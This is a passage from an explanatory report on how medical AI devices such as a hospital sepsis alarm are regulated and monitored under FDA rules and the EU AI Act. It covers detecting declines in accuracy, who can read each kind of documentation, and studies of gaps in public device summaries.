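| AI Act from August 2028, if it still covers devices | Technical documentation with details of the data and a monitoring plan | Expected accuracy and known circumstances that could reduce it | Corrective action and notice to customers if the alarm breaks the rules; notice to authorities if it poses a risk |
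| Code of practice | Nothing, because the alarm is not a general-purpose model | Nothing | Nothing |

Everything in the last column depends on someone noticing the fall. Suppose the hospital has 100 sepsis patients a year and the alarm catches 50 of them. The 95% interval is 40% to 60%, so after a year the hospital can't confidently tell a real decline from chance. A second year like the first would narrow the interval to 43% to 57%.

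The company has more data but could still miss the problem. If the other nine hospitals also have 100 cases each and the alarm catches 60% of them, the overall figure is 59%, which looks normal. To find the problem, the company has to compare the hospitals. Article 72 would require it to collect and analyse performance data, which makes this comparison possible, but does not say that it must report each hospital separately.

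Reports of harm are unlikely to fill this gap. American hospitals must report a death to the FDA if they have reason to think a device may have contributed to it. But when an alarm fails to sound, staff see a patient who became ill and no obvious sign of a fault. To find out how many cases the alarm missed, they would have to review its scores for patients who developed sepsis.

These rules also set no threshold for a fall in accuracy. If the company promised 60% accuracy and a hospital measured 50%, the hospital could argue that the product failed to meet its stated accuracy. The same result would be consistent with the instructions if the company had written only that "performance may vary between hospitals". A precise figure therefore exposes the developer to more legal risk than a vague warning, although it is much more useful to the hospital.

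### Who can read the documents

Much of this information never becomes public:

| Document | Readers |
| --- | --- |
| Full application to the FDA | The FDA |
| FDA summary of an authorised device | The public |
| Source attributes | Users of the certified software |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | The outside assessor, and national authorities on request |
| Instructions for use under the AI Act | Customers, and for most stand-alone systems also the public through an EU database |
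| Safety report under the code of practice | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |

A hospital comparing alarms before buying one therefore relies mostly on the FDA's public summaries and on whatever suppliers choose to show it. The summaries often lack the facts needed to assess distribution shift. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices. The summaries for 93 of them did not report evaluation at more than one site. All but four of the devices had been tested only in retrospective studies, which use records of past patients. The researchers also trained their own programs to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays, and these did worse on images from other hospitals.

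Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found similar gaps in the summaries of 692 devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% left out their ages. A hospital that treats mainly elderly people could not tell from most summaries whether the developer had tested the device on elderly patients. Only 9% mentioned a prospective study for monitoring the device after sale.

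These counts cover only what the public summaries report, and the FDA may have seen much more. For example, a manufacturer may have recorded patients' ages even if the summary omits them. Later summaries could also be more informative, because the FDA now recommends that summaries for devices with a change control plan describe the planned modifications, how the manufacturer will test them and how users will learn of them.

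European buyers have had even less information. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documents for 14 radiology products on sale in the EU against a list of questions about transparency. The median product got 29% of the available points, and the documents often lacked information on training data and limits to use. EU device law requires public summaries only for implants and devices in the highest risk class.

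Results from monitoring are harder still to obtain. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six suppliers. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. The public learned of the demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.
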